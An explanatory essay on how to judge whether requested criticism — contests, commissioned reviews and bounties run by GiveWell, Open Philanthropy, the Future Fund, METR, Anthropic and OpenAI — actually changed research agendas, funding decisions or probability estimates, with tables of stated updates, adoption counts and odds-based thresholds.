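# How to judge whether requested criticism changed a research agenda or a funding priority

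## Requested criticism and the steps by which it could change a decision

Solicited criticism is criticism that an organisation has asked for. A charity evaluator may offer prizes to anyone who finds mistakes in its calculations, a foundation may pay academics to assess a research group before funding it, and an AI company may show an outside evaluator its internal evidence and invite objections. The organisation that asks, called the commissioning organisation, has an interest in saying the exercise was worthwhile. But outsiders can partly check whether the criticism changed anything by looking at what the organisation later published, funded, stopped and staffed.

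Such criticism usually addresses a research agenda or a funding priority. A research agenda is the set of questions and projects a group has chosen to spend staff time on. A funding priority is the share of a budget that a funder gives to one kind of work, or the standard it uses to approve grants for that work. In 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell generally funded only programmes that it estimated to be at least ten times as cost-effective as handing out cash, according to a staff member's comment under *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022). A critique could challenge that threshold or the estimate that a given programme meets it.

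### Contests, reviews and bounties

An open contest lets anyone submit a critique and pays for the entries that judges rate highest. Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022), in *Announcing a contest*, set aside $100,000 for critiques of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Judges were to consider how far each entry had changed their minds about something important, and the organisers offered another $100,000 for work likely to cause a major change of course. They planned to name the winners within a month of the deadline, which is too soon for most budgets or projects to have changed. A prize is evidence that some judges found an entry persuasive, but it is weak evidence about the criticised organisations, because a panel of individuals cannot commit them to anything, even when some of their staff sit on it.

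An organisation that commissions a review picks the reviewers, and often the material too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, did this in 2016 while considering a grant to MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. It asked its own technical advisers to review a handful of MIRI's results and sent most of those results to outside academics as well. Commissioned reviewers can go deeper than contest entrants because they see more, but the commissioning organisation keeps more control. In the spring of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but it allowed the review to be published without redactions.

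The AI Futures Project offered $100 for any error in its scenario *AI 2027*, and at least $250 for changing its forecasters' minds on a forecast important enough to alter the scenario substantially, according to its *About Us*. Each payment is a record that the organisation accepted a point, since it pays only when it agrees. However, this means the organisation is judging criticism of its own work.

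### The path from a critique to different work

A critique leads to different work only if several things happen in order. Someone with influence over the plan reads the critique and accepts at least one of its points. That point changes a belief on which the plan depends, and the new belief changes a decision. The decision then shifts money or staff time, and the people who receive them do something different.

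An indicator is an observable fact that someone offers as evidence of an effect. Published statements, revised probabilities, reallocated money, ended projects and changes in hiring can all be indicators, but they are evidence of different steps on this path.

| Step | Indicator that bears on it | Why the next step may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the critique | A published reply, if it engages with the content | The reader may understand the point and reject it |
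| The organisation accepts a point | A published statement, especially one that answers the points one by one | The point may be right and too small to matter |
| A belief moves | A revised probability, or a statement that a view has changed | The old decision may still look best under the new belief |
| A decision changes | A published statement of the new plan | Nobody may fund or staff the new plan |
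| Money or staff time moves | Moved money, altered hiring | Recipients may carry on with the same work |
| People do different work | Ended projects, and what replaced them | Different work need not be better work |

Research on how practitioners use social science gives some idea of how much can be lost between steps. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked Canadian social scientists how far their research from the previous five years had progressed through six successive stages, from sending results to practitioners to seeing practitioners apply them. Of 1,229 scholars, 800 reached the stage where practitioners read and understood the work, and 412 reached the last stage. No single stage between those two lost more than about a fifth of the scholars who had reached the previous one, but together the losses came to nearly half of the 800. The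 scholars were reporting their own influence, and a stage counted as reached if the thing happened even "sometimes", so the real losses were probably larger.

A funder's budget can change when no one's beliefs have, because a donor gave more or staff left. For solicited criticism, it is therefore unsafe to assume, as in their ladder, that each step depends on the one before it. Evidence of a later step does not establish the earlier ones either.

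Anthropic accepted one of METR's criticisms of its February 2026 risk report without changing the report's conclusion. The report argued that the model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, none of whom, the company wrote, believed that the model met the relevant threshold. METR objected that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) then published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and dropped this objection from the second. It kept the arguably more important objection that the least alarming answer on the survey form was a chance below 50 percent, which cannot distinguish a negligible risk from a 49 percent one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests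 of the model, so Anthropic could concede the miscount without reconsidering any decision.

A critic can also be right about a point that matters little. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that US tariffs could add 15 to 17 percent or more to the cost of an advanced AI data centre. In a round-up of reactions to its *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project did not dispute the figure, but replied that the computing power behind the largest AI systems grows about fourfold a year, so the tariffs would probably cause a delay of a few months at most.

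Outsiders may overrate the step from belief to decision more than any other. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications with residents, with help from a national team. These cities had asked for the evidence and helped to produce it. They adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the result did not strongly predict which ones. The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already sent out rather than introduced a new one, and the researchers' leading explanation is organisational inertia. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) reported that both experts and practitioners had expected evidence to matter more than it did. City communications are very different from research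 agendas, but the result suggests that a modest critique of a document an organisation rewrites every year could change more than a powerful critique that calls for a new programme.

Criticism may affect a funding decision without changing the research. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had doubts about MIRI's agent foundations agenda, mathematical work on how to build highly reliable reasoning systems, and the foundation gave MIRI less than it might have. MIRI (2016) announced that it would use the grant to study the questions in that agenda and in a newer one on machine learning, and that the money would help it double its research team again. The agenda the reviewers had criticised went ahead with more staff.

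### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Scholars of public policy faced a similar problem decades ago, when governments began paying for social science and wanted to know whether anyone used it. The sociologist Carol Weiss set out seven meanings of "use" in a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later writers mostly work with a shorter list that includes instrumental use, in which evidence bears directly on a decision; conceptual use, in which it changes how people think about a problem; and symbolic use, in which it lends credibility to a position that someone already holds. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats "tactical", "political" and "symbolic" as names for the same kind of use, while the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy*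 (2012) lists tactical and symbolic use separately.

Landry and colleagues define instrumental use more strictly, as knowledge leading people to a decision they would not have made otherwise. Applying this definition requires a counterfactual, an account of what the organisation would have believed or done without the criticism. Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision is a good candidate for such use. The foundation rejected the option of giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, gave $500,000, and named its doubts after the reviews as the main reason for limiting the grant. But the foundation had not adopted the larger grant as a plan, so the size of the change depends on the starting point chosen.

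A decision by the same funder a year later comes close to a conceptual case. Open Philanthropy (2017) had received a very positive review of one MIRI result from a highly regarded machine learning researcher. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the work had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. It also raised the grant, to $3.75 million over three years. If it had not, the review would have changed only the funder's thinking, and an outsider who looked only at the money would have missed the effect.

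Symbolic use is harder to illustrate fairly because the label depends on motive. Weiss's examples came from government agencies that paid for research to deflect criticism or to win academic allies who would defend their budgets. The equivalent here would be a funder that had settled on a programme, ran a contest, and then cited the contest as proof that the programme had survived scrutiny. Vaintrob and colleagues evidently foresaw this suspicion, since they wrote that their contest was not meant to make the movement look open-minded "in a performative way", though an insincere organiser could have written the same thing.

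Weiss thought direct effects on decisions were rare. She called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned research to settle a pending choice, because this requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and do not offend strong political interests. A foundation weighing a single grant meets more of these conditions than a legislature does, because it has few decision-makers and a question that outside experts can at least partly answer. Her pessimism probably applies better to critiques of a whole agenda, where no particular decision is pending.

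The three categories are also hard to separate in practice. The National Research Council concluded that observers cannot access the thinking of people who use evidence, and that those people probably could not draw sharp distinctions themselves. An organisation may sincerely but wrongly say that a critique persuaded it.

### Something changed, or the criticism changed it

Attribution means deciding how much of an observed change the criticism caused. The main alternative explanation is background drift, which means that views or budgets were already changing for other reasons, such as news about AI progress.

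Events at Anthropic in November 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether criticism influenced a decision. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which it meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. On 5 November METR published a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a report from August. METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the acceleration threshold.

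Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold earlier in the same week, before METR's publication (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), so this may not be a case of criticism leading to a concession. Anthropic said it was going by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). On that account, METR and Anthropic were both responding to the same acceleration.

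The chronology does not settle that, because the criticism reached Anthropic before it was published. METR's staff had worked on the wider investigation for months with access to internal data, and Anthropic had the right to redact their text before it came out. The company could have absorbed METR's view well before it wrote the earlier, more tentative statement. An outsider cannot tell from the record whether METR changed the company's position or the company was already changing it.

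It is somewhat easier to judge whether a critique changed a decision when the organisation names it as a cause, but some doubt usually remains. Open Philanthropy credited its 2017 increase in funding for MIRI largely to the favourable review and to the several other grants it had since made in the field, which meant that a large grant to MIRI would no longer look like an outsized endorsement. It did not say how much each reason contributed to the increase.

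### Four tests for an indicator

One of four questions that help to sort strong indicators from weak ones is whether outsiders can observe the change or depend on the organisation to tell them about it. Anthropic's unused veto over METR's spring review matters here because, where such vetoes exist, the reviews that reach the public may be the more favourable ones.

An indicator is more useful if it is hard to fake. An organisation can easily publish a paragraph thanking its critics, but it is unlikely to give up a project that its staff wanted to continue just to appear responsive.

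Indicators differ in how close they are to the decision. A cancelled grant is itself the decision, while a revised probability is at least one step away from any grant.

A change is stronger evidence that the critique had an effect when it closely matches what the critique recommended. If Anthropic corrects the count of survey answers in the way METR described, few other explanations are plausible, whereas a larger budget for AI safety could have many causes unrelated to the critique.

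Early signs that criticism changed a decision, such as a corrected sentence, can often be traced to a particular comment but take little effort to produce. Later signs, such as a moved budget, require a larger commitment but tend to be hard to trace to any one criticism. A persuasive case therefore usually needs at least one of each, with a record of the reasoning that connects them. Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision comes closer to this than most. The foundation committed money, explained the amount, and published anonymised reviews of three of the papers, so readers can compare its reasons with what the critics wrote. It did not publish how much it would have given without the reviews.

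## Published statements and point-by-point replies

A stated update is a public statement by the commissioning organisation that its view or plan has changed. It is often the first evidence of an effect that outsiders see. It is easy to make, so its value depends on how much checkable detail it contains.

### What a stated update must contain

To count as evidence, a stated update should give the old position, the new position, the critique responsible, the decision affected and a date. Without the old position, readers cannot tell a change of mind from a restatement. The new position should be specific enough that readers could later tell if the organisation acted against it. The organisation should also say which point in the critique persuaded it, because most critiques make several points and the easiest ones to accept are often the least important. If it names no decision, readers can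 conclude at most that someone's opinion changed.

Readers can compare dates to check that a critique came before a change, but the critique's publication date is often the wrong one to use because the recipient may have seen the critique earlier. On 25 March, METR sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, about six weeks before the review became public. Any change Anthropic made in April would look independent of the review to a reader who used the publication date.

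In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. An earlier filing gives its old position. The sentence Zinner quotes from the November filing gives the company's reasons but doesn't mention an outside critic. In a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) dated one day before the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Readers could easily mistake the system card for the old position and wrongly conclude that Anthropic reversed its position overnight.

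### From thanks to completed change

Stated updates also differ in how far they commit the organisation. Thanking critics commits it to nothing. Conceding that a point is right, or worth considering, is somewhat stronger, since critics can quote the concession later. A promise of future work counts for much more if it has a deadline and no conditions. The strongest statement describes a completed change that outsiders can check in the revised document.

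Most organisations can offer little more than intentions in the weeks after a contest closes, so an early statement full of them is no sign of bad faith. But readers should discount those intentions until the organisation acts on them. Even the cities that DellaVigna and colleagues studied adopted only about a quarter of the changes they had tested.

### GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest

GiveWell received 49 entries in its 2022 contest. It awarded two first prizes of $20,000 and eight honourable mentions of $5,000, and paid the other 39 entrants $500 each. The prizes are poor evidence that GiveWell accepted the criticism, because it wrote that it did not agree with every critique even in the ten best entries.

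A GiveWell researcher read all 49 entries, split them into 100 separate suggestions and built an internal dashboard to track them. For each suggestion, the dashboard showed whether GiveWell planned further work and how high a priority that work was. This is close to an itemised reply, which lists each criticism with the organisation's decision to accept, reject or defer it and the reasons for that decision. It is not quite one, because GiveWell could plan to look into a suggestion without accepting it.

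In public, GiveWell replied in detail only to the two first-prize entries. Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present had examined its analysis of programmes that chlorinate drinking water, including one called Dispensers for Safe Water. GiveWell's replies to them were mixed:

| Suggestion | GiveWell's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Include a trial that GiveWell had left out of its estimate of lives saved | The trial's implied effect is implausible and would dominate the result | Rejected |
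| Replace a cap on implausibly large effects with a formal statistical method | GiveWell will consider it in more depth | Deferred |
| Revise the ages at which the programmes prevent deaths | The present assumption is reasonable | Rejected |
| Revise the medical costs that the programmes save | The published method is outdated, and GiveWell already uses another internally | Accepted, but already known |
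| Discount future benefits and future costs | GiveWell generally wants to discount benefits and had not done so here; it is less sure about costs | Partly accepted |
| Revise the costs of one type of chlorination | The figures are very rough, and GiveWell expects to learn more | Deferred |
| Review a calculation of how other funders would respond | Probably an error, with a small effect | Correction promised if confirmed |

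Only a point-by-point reply shows how much criticism an organisation rejected, and GiveWell gave reasons that the critics could dispute. It expected the accepted points to change its estimate for Dispensers for Safe Water by about 5 to 10 percent. It did not say in which direction, though the entrants' combined changes had made the programme look worse.

Whether a change of that size matters depends on how close a programme is to GiveWell's threshold of ten times cash. A programme at 10.5 times would fall just below the threshold after a 5 percent cut, but one at 15 times would stay well above it. GiveWell expected that the contest might shift money between programmes but was unlikely to change which charities it recommends.

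The other first-prize winner, Noah Haber, argued that a funder that simply picks the programmes with the highest estimates will tend to pick those whose estimates are most uncertain, because some of them look good only by luck. GiveWell conceded that people had raised the issue before and that it had never fully addressed it. The entry moved GiveWell towards treating uncertainty more systematically. But GiveWell had doubts about the method Haber recommended, partly because it could make the models harder for outsiders to follow, and thought it was too early to say how any programme's estimate would change. GiveWell therefore reported a change in belief and named both its old position and the critique, but had not yet made a decision.

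GiveWell also disclosed that some entrants told it nothing new. A few proposed changes very similar to what it already did, because they had missed a calculation that was in a separate spreadsheet or unclearly labeled. Others questioned how it calculated deaths prevented by the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. GiveWell had known for some time that this calculation was badly structured, and had built a corrected version several months earlier but not yet published it. It did not think any entrant had identified the precise problem. GiveWell said entries like these helped it set priorities. That is a smaller effect than discovering an error, but it still counts if the correction came out sooner as a result.

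### Checking GiveWell's promises against its changelog

A reader can check some of these statements against GiveWell's public changelog of its cost-effectiveness analysis and its archive of past versions. The 2023 changelog lists 43 changes across four versions. A typical entry describes the change, the reason for it and its effect on the estimates.

The promised malaria correction appears to be in the version of 13 June 2023, about six months after GiveWell wrote that it would likely publish the revision in the next few months. GiveWell changed how it modelled the effect of nets on deaths, increased its allowance for deaths that malaria causes indirectly, and revised its count of people sleeping under each net. Together these changes raised its estimates for the Against Malaria Foundation by 4 to 27 percent, depending on the place. The changelog also lists an April 2023 change that matches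 the deworming critique that inspired the contest.

No 2023 entry in the changelog mentions the water programmes. That is weak evidence of a broken promise, because every entry that names a charity concerns one of six others, so the changelog may not have covered the water analysis. Dispensers for Safe Water also later lost its funding, which makes it harder to trace what happened to the suggestions.

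The changelog can also help rule out false matches. One honourable mention went to Isobel Phillips, who argued that better modelling of insecticide resistance could change the Against Malaria Foundation's cost per life saved by up to 20 percent. In June 2023 GiveWell changed its adjustment for insecticide resistance in the Democratic Republic of the Congo because, it said, the charity planned to buy nets treated with a second insecticide. A reader who saw only the two headings might credit Phillips with the change.

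Two entrants won an honourable mention for criticising GiveWell's model of a vaccination programme in Nigeria. In August 2023 GiveWell revised the model's method for estimating vaccination coverage, and its estimates fell by 13 to 91 percent in every state but one. GiveWell explained that surveys had shown coverage to vary widely between states. It did not mention the contest, so readers cannot tell whether the entry prompted GiveWell to re-examine its method. The revision was also far larger than the 5 to 10 percent that GiveWell expected from a first-prize entry, so a large change does not imply that a top-prize critique prompted it.

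GiveWell could easily remove much of this doubt by noting beside each logged change which of the 100 suggestions, if any, led to it.

### OpenAI's reply to METR in 2025

In a commissioned review, both sides may publish a count of accepted recommendations, and the counts may differ. In 2025 the AI company OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone would be able to download and modify. It asked METR and two other outside reviewers to examine how it had tested whether someone could turn the model to dangerous uses. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI told METR which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives totals for all three reviewers.

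| Recommendations | Who counted | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| All three reviewers, total | OpenAI | 11 of 22 |
| All three reviewers, urgent only | OpenAI | 9 of 12 |
| METR only, total | OpenAI, as METR reports it | 9 of 17 |
| METR only, total | METR | 8 of 17 |
| METR only, urgent | METR | 5 of 6 |

The difference between nine and eight probably comes from one urgent recommendation, that OpenAI set clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy treats a model as much more dangerous. OpenAI listed clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it had implemented. METR classed the recommendation as only partly addressed because OpenAI had published neither clear criteria nor a justification for them. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks,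 but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR's stricter count seems better, since thresholds that nobody outside the company can see do not satisfy a request for clear criteria.

The totals are also difficult to reconcile. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and METR counted 17 of its own, six of them urgent. That leaves the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. The reviewers' recommendations may have overlapped, or the two organisations may have counted them differently. A numbered public list would have settled this. OpenAI published a partial list, in which it described what it had implemented and explained why it had not adopted three urgent recommendations. By its own count it had declined another eight, for which it gave no public reasons.

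OpenAI had also limited what the reviewers could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation was in scope only if it concerned better testing, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out by OpenAI within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. The adoption rate therefore describes how OpenAI responded to feasible improvements in its tests, not how it would have treated a recommendation to delay the release by six months. OpenAI still declined about half of the recommendations even though it had ruled out slow and expensive ones in advance, which suggests that it did not accept recommendations automatically.

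METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It reported that the approval process did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. METR had originally compared the published version of OpenAI's paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded on the threshold criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. The edit removed OpenAI's earlier position, which readers need to judge what the review changed.

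### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on model risks since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which it saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In several later reviews, METR documented Anthropic's response more fully than it could document OpenAI's.

The clearest record is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 acts on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic shared a draft on 11 February, METR returned an initial review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version and listed the objections it had dropped: two significant issues, six minor ones and one already resolved in private correspondence. The list includes the old text,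 the objection and the dates. The revision came within a week of the initial review, so few other causes for the changes are plausible.

METR's grading of its objections shows how much this changed. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if it is serious enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. It raised no critical issues. Its two major disagreements, both about the strength of Anthropic's evidence, remained after the revision. Anthropic improved its argument in response to the criticism, but the exchange never challenged the report's conclusion, because METR had agreed from the start that the risk was very low.

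An objection can disappear because the critic changed position. In some cases Anthropic gave METR more information, and METR withdrew or downgraded an objection. A count of resolved issues can mix these cases with concessions by the organisation unless the critic separates them, as METR did here.

It also matters whether the organisation has made the change in public. The revised sabotage report was private when METR reviewed it, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble it. In its review of the February 2026 report on automated research, METR dropped its objection to the miscounted survey answer and a minor one about a missing word before Anthropic had made either edit. The review therefore looks like a record of completed changes, although these edits were only expected. METR told readers to rely on its original review and promised another version if the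 final edits materially affected its opinions.

When the critic keeps the record, the organisation has less chance to present itself too favourably. But METR has its own reasons to want its reviews to look influential, and it does not publish entirely freely. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the text. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but kept their conclusions.

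The following month Anthropic redacted far more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but they cannot compare a later change at Anthropic with evidence they have never seen.

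### What public auditors learned about counting

Public auditors have tracked what happens to their recommendations for decades. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, publicly lists each recommendation as open, implemented or closed without implementation. It mainly measures the share that agencies implement within four years, because in its experience they seldom act on recommendations still open after that. In recent years the share has been about 70 to 77 percent.

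That rate is higher than OpenAI's, but the comparison means little because federal agencies had four years and faced pressure from Congress, while OpenAI had a few weeks. The auditors' practice is useful because someone other than the audited agency goes back and checks. GiveWell's changelog lets outsiders do some of this checking, but they have to match promises to entries by hand.

Easy recommendations inflate an implementation rate. An agency scores 90 percent if it follows nine recommendations to correct forms but ignores a tenth to stop a dangerous programme. Auditors who want a high rate can also make recommendations they expect the agency to accept. The Government Accountability Office partly deals with this by identifying priority recommendations and tracking them separately. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which assesses the Bank's work, used to track for several years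 whether managers had completed agreed actions. In the early 2020s it moved towards asking whether the Bank was making progress on the outcome a recommendation was meant to achieve.

A count of adopted recommendations should separate them by importance. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of six urgent recommendations and three of the other 11, so the overall rate of about half understates how responsive the company was on urgent matters. However, all six urgent recommendations had passed the 14-day rule, and nobody knows how many important ones the rule excluded. A single adoption rate for GiveWell's 100 suggestions would also hide differences in importance, since an unclear spreadsheet label and Haber's argument about uncertainty could each count as one suggestion.

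### How far to trust an organisation's account of its own mind

An honest organisation may still misreport what changed its view, because people are bad at remembering what they used to believe. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams tested this in *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018). They asked participants how effective spanking is for disciplining children, and in a later session gave them a one-sided text that either supported or contradicted their view. Those who read a contradicting text were more likely to change their view. When participants then tried to recall their original answers, their recollections tended to shift towards their new beliefs.

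Research on hindsight supports this. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

These experiments tested individuals on topics far from grant-making, and an organisation that keeps written records should do better. But people who think they have always held their present view will underreport a critique's influence, and may sincerely write that they already knew the point. GiveWell's claim that it already knew about the malaria calculation is more credible than most such claims, because GiveWell referred to a corrected version it had built months before, and a matching correction later appeared. A dated copy of the internal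 version would have made the claim more credible still.

Judges of contests such as Vaintrob and colleagues' can make the same error when they assess how much an entry changed their minds. Judges who wrote down their views before reading the entries would not have to rely on memory.

Reputation probably has the opposite effect. GiveWell calls transparency one of its core values, and donors who share that value may think better of it for admitting errors. Conceding a small mistake does such an organisation's reputation little harm and may even help it. Admitting that it should not have recommended a charity, or that a past grant was wasted, is more damaging and therefore more credible. Statements that make the exercise look less important also deserve some extra trust. GiveWell said its contest was worth doing, as nearly every organiser would, but it also volunteered that the entries would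 probably not change its list of recommended charities.

There is no reason to expect the effects of faulty memory and concern for reputation to cancel out. Each effect depends on who writes the statement and what they stand to gain, and outsiders can't measure either. Outsiders can compare dated documents from before and after the critique. GiveWell's archive makes this possible, but OpenAI's rule on confidential drafts prevents it.

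## Revised probability estimates

A probability revision is a change in a numerical estimate, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, between two dates. If an organisation recorded its first estimate before reading a critique, outsiders have something more definite to check than a statement that someone found an argument helpful.

### Comparing like with like

A revised estimate can be compared with an earlier one only if the same people answered the same question both times. Newspapers got this wrong after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, eight months after its scenario *AI 2027*. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several articles compared the year the scenario's authors had once thought most likely with a new median, the date by which they saw a 50 percent chance. Their medians had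 always been later than their most likely year, so part of the reported delay came from switching between the two measures. Some articles also attributed dates to co-author Daniel Kokotajlo that came from settings chosen by his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected slower progress.

The question being forecast can also change without anyone intending it. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of the authors had already assumed this, although their published materials implied the opposite. A reader who compares their forecasts from before and after August may therefore be comparing answers to slightly different questions.

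A change in a panel's membership can shift its average estimate, and this can be mistaken for a change of mind. Suppose four judges put the chance of some event at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent, for an average of 22.5 percent. If the fourth judge leaves, the average falls to 15 percent, even though the other three have kept their estimates.

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much persuasion a revision took. A five-point move from 50 to 55 percent is a modest adjustment, but one from 1 to 6 percent goes from near-dismissal to real concern. The difference is visible in the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p / (1 − p). The first move multiplies the odds by 1.22, and the second multiplies them by about 6.3.

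This ratio is useful because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets measures the strength of the evidence and does not depend on the reader's starting estimate. Two readers who agree on how strong an argument is should multiply their odds by the same factor, even if their probabilities change by very different amounts. If an essay halves the odds for both, a reader who starts at 45 percent drops 16 percentage points to 29 percent, and a reader who starts at 10 percent drops less than five points, to about 5 percent.

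### Direction and noise

A forecaster who expects a contest to lower an estimate should lower it before the contest starts. The possible changes that remain, weighted by their probabilities, must then average zero. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, give figures that illustrate this. A forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some informative event at 20 percent. The estimate will fall to 6.2 percent if the event happens and rise to 29.7 percent if it does not. A small rise is therefore likely, but the smaller chance of a large fall offsets it, and the average stays at 25 percent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

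A commissioning organisation therefore cannot sensibly promise that criticism will make it more worried or less worried, but it can say how far it expects its estimate to move. An organisation that expects hardly any movement does not expect to learn much about the probability.

A long run of revisions in one direction is a warning sign, though not proof of a mistake. Lifland's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. He may have reacted too weakly to each piece of evidence, or events may have repeatedly surprised him in the same direction. The rule about averages strictly applies to probabilities, not median dates, but five consecutive moves to an earlier date still need an explanation. If he was reacting too weakly, a critique that arrived partway through the run could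 get credit for a revision that earlier evidence should already have produced.

Small revisions may be noise. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 15 or 17 percent, and the same person could give either answer on different days. Someone who rounds to multiples of five must also report either no change or a change of at least five points. An organisation could estimate this noise by asking its staff for the same probability twice before they read any criticism. A revision no larger than the typical difference between those two answers would be weak evidence that the criticism had an effect.

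### The Future Fund's published thresholds

The Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went further than most organisations in saying in advance what would count as a change of mind. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) gave the fund's current probabilities on three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of these probabilities to a stated threshold. The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the rest of the team's views, so entrants at least knew whose mind they had to change.

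| Question | Starting point | Threshold | Change in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control causes an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | −8 | 0.43 |
| Same question | 15% | 35% | +20 | 3.05 |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | −10 | 0.44 |
| Same question | 20% | 45% | +25 | 3.27 |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | −30 | 0.29 |

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's future potential. On that question, the upper threshold of 35 percent is two and a half times as far from the original estimate in percentage points as the lower threshold of 7 percent. The difference is much smaller in odds. Evidence would have had to divide the odds by 2.3 to bring the estimate down to 7 percent, or multiply them by 3.05 to raise it to 35 percent. Sceptics therefore had an easier target than pessimists,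 but by less than the gap in percentage points implies.

To win $1.5 million, an entrant had to move the probability of catastrophe, or of AGI by 2043, below 3 percent or above 75 percent. Moving from 15 to 75 percent multiplies the odds by 17. By the rule about averages, if Beckstead sincerely held the 15 percent estimate, he could give himself at most a one in five chance of later reaching 75 percent, because a higher chance would by itself have put his current estimate above 15 percent. The same reasoning gives at most a 43 percent chance of reaching 35 percent.

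Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they strongly suspected the fund was wrong in at least one of three ways: its interest in AI was a misguided sideshow, AI deserved even more of its attention, or it was focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem. This suspicion was consistent with their stated probabilities because the first error would mean the fund paid too much attention to AI and the second would mean it paid too little.

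The fund concentrated the largest prizes on large changes partly because these would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. A drawback of this design is that it can overlook modest critiques that add up to a large change. Three independent essays that each cut the odds of catastrophe by a quarter would together lower the estimate from 15 percent to just under 7, while any one of them would lower it only to about 12. The rules allowed for this by letting the fund split a prize between entries that reached a threshold together.

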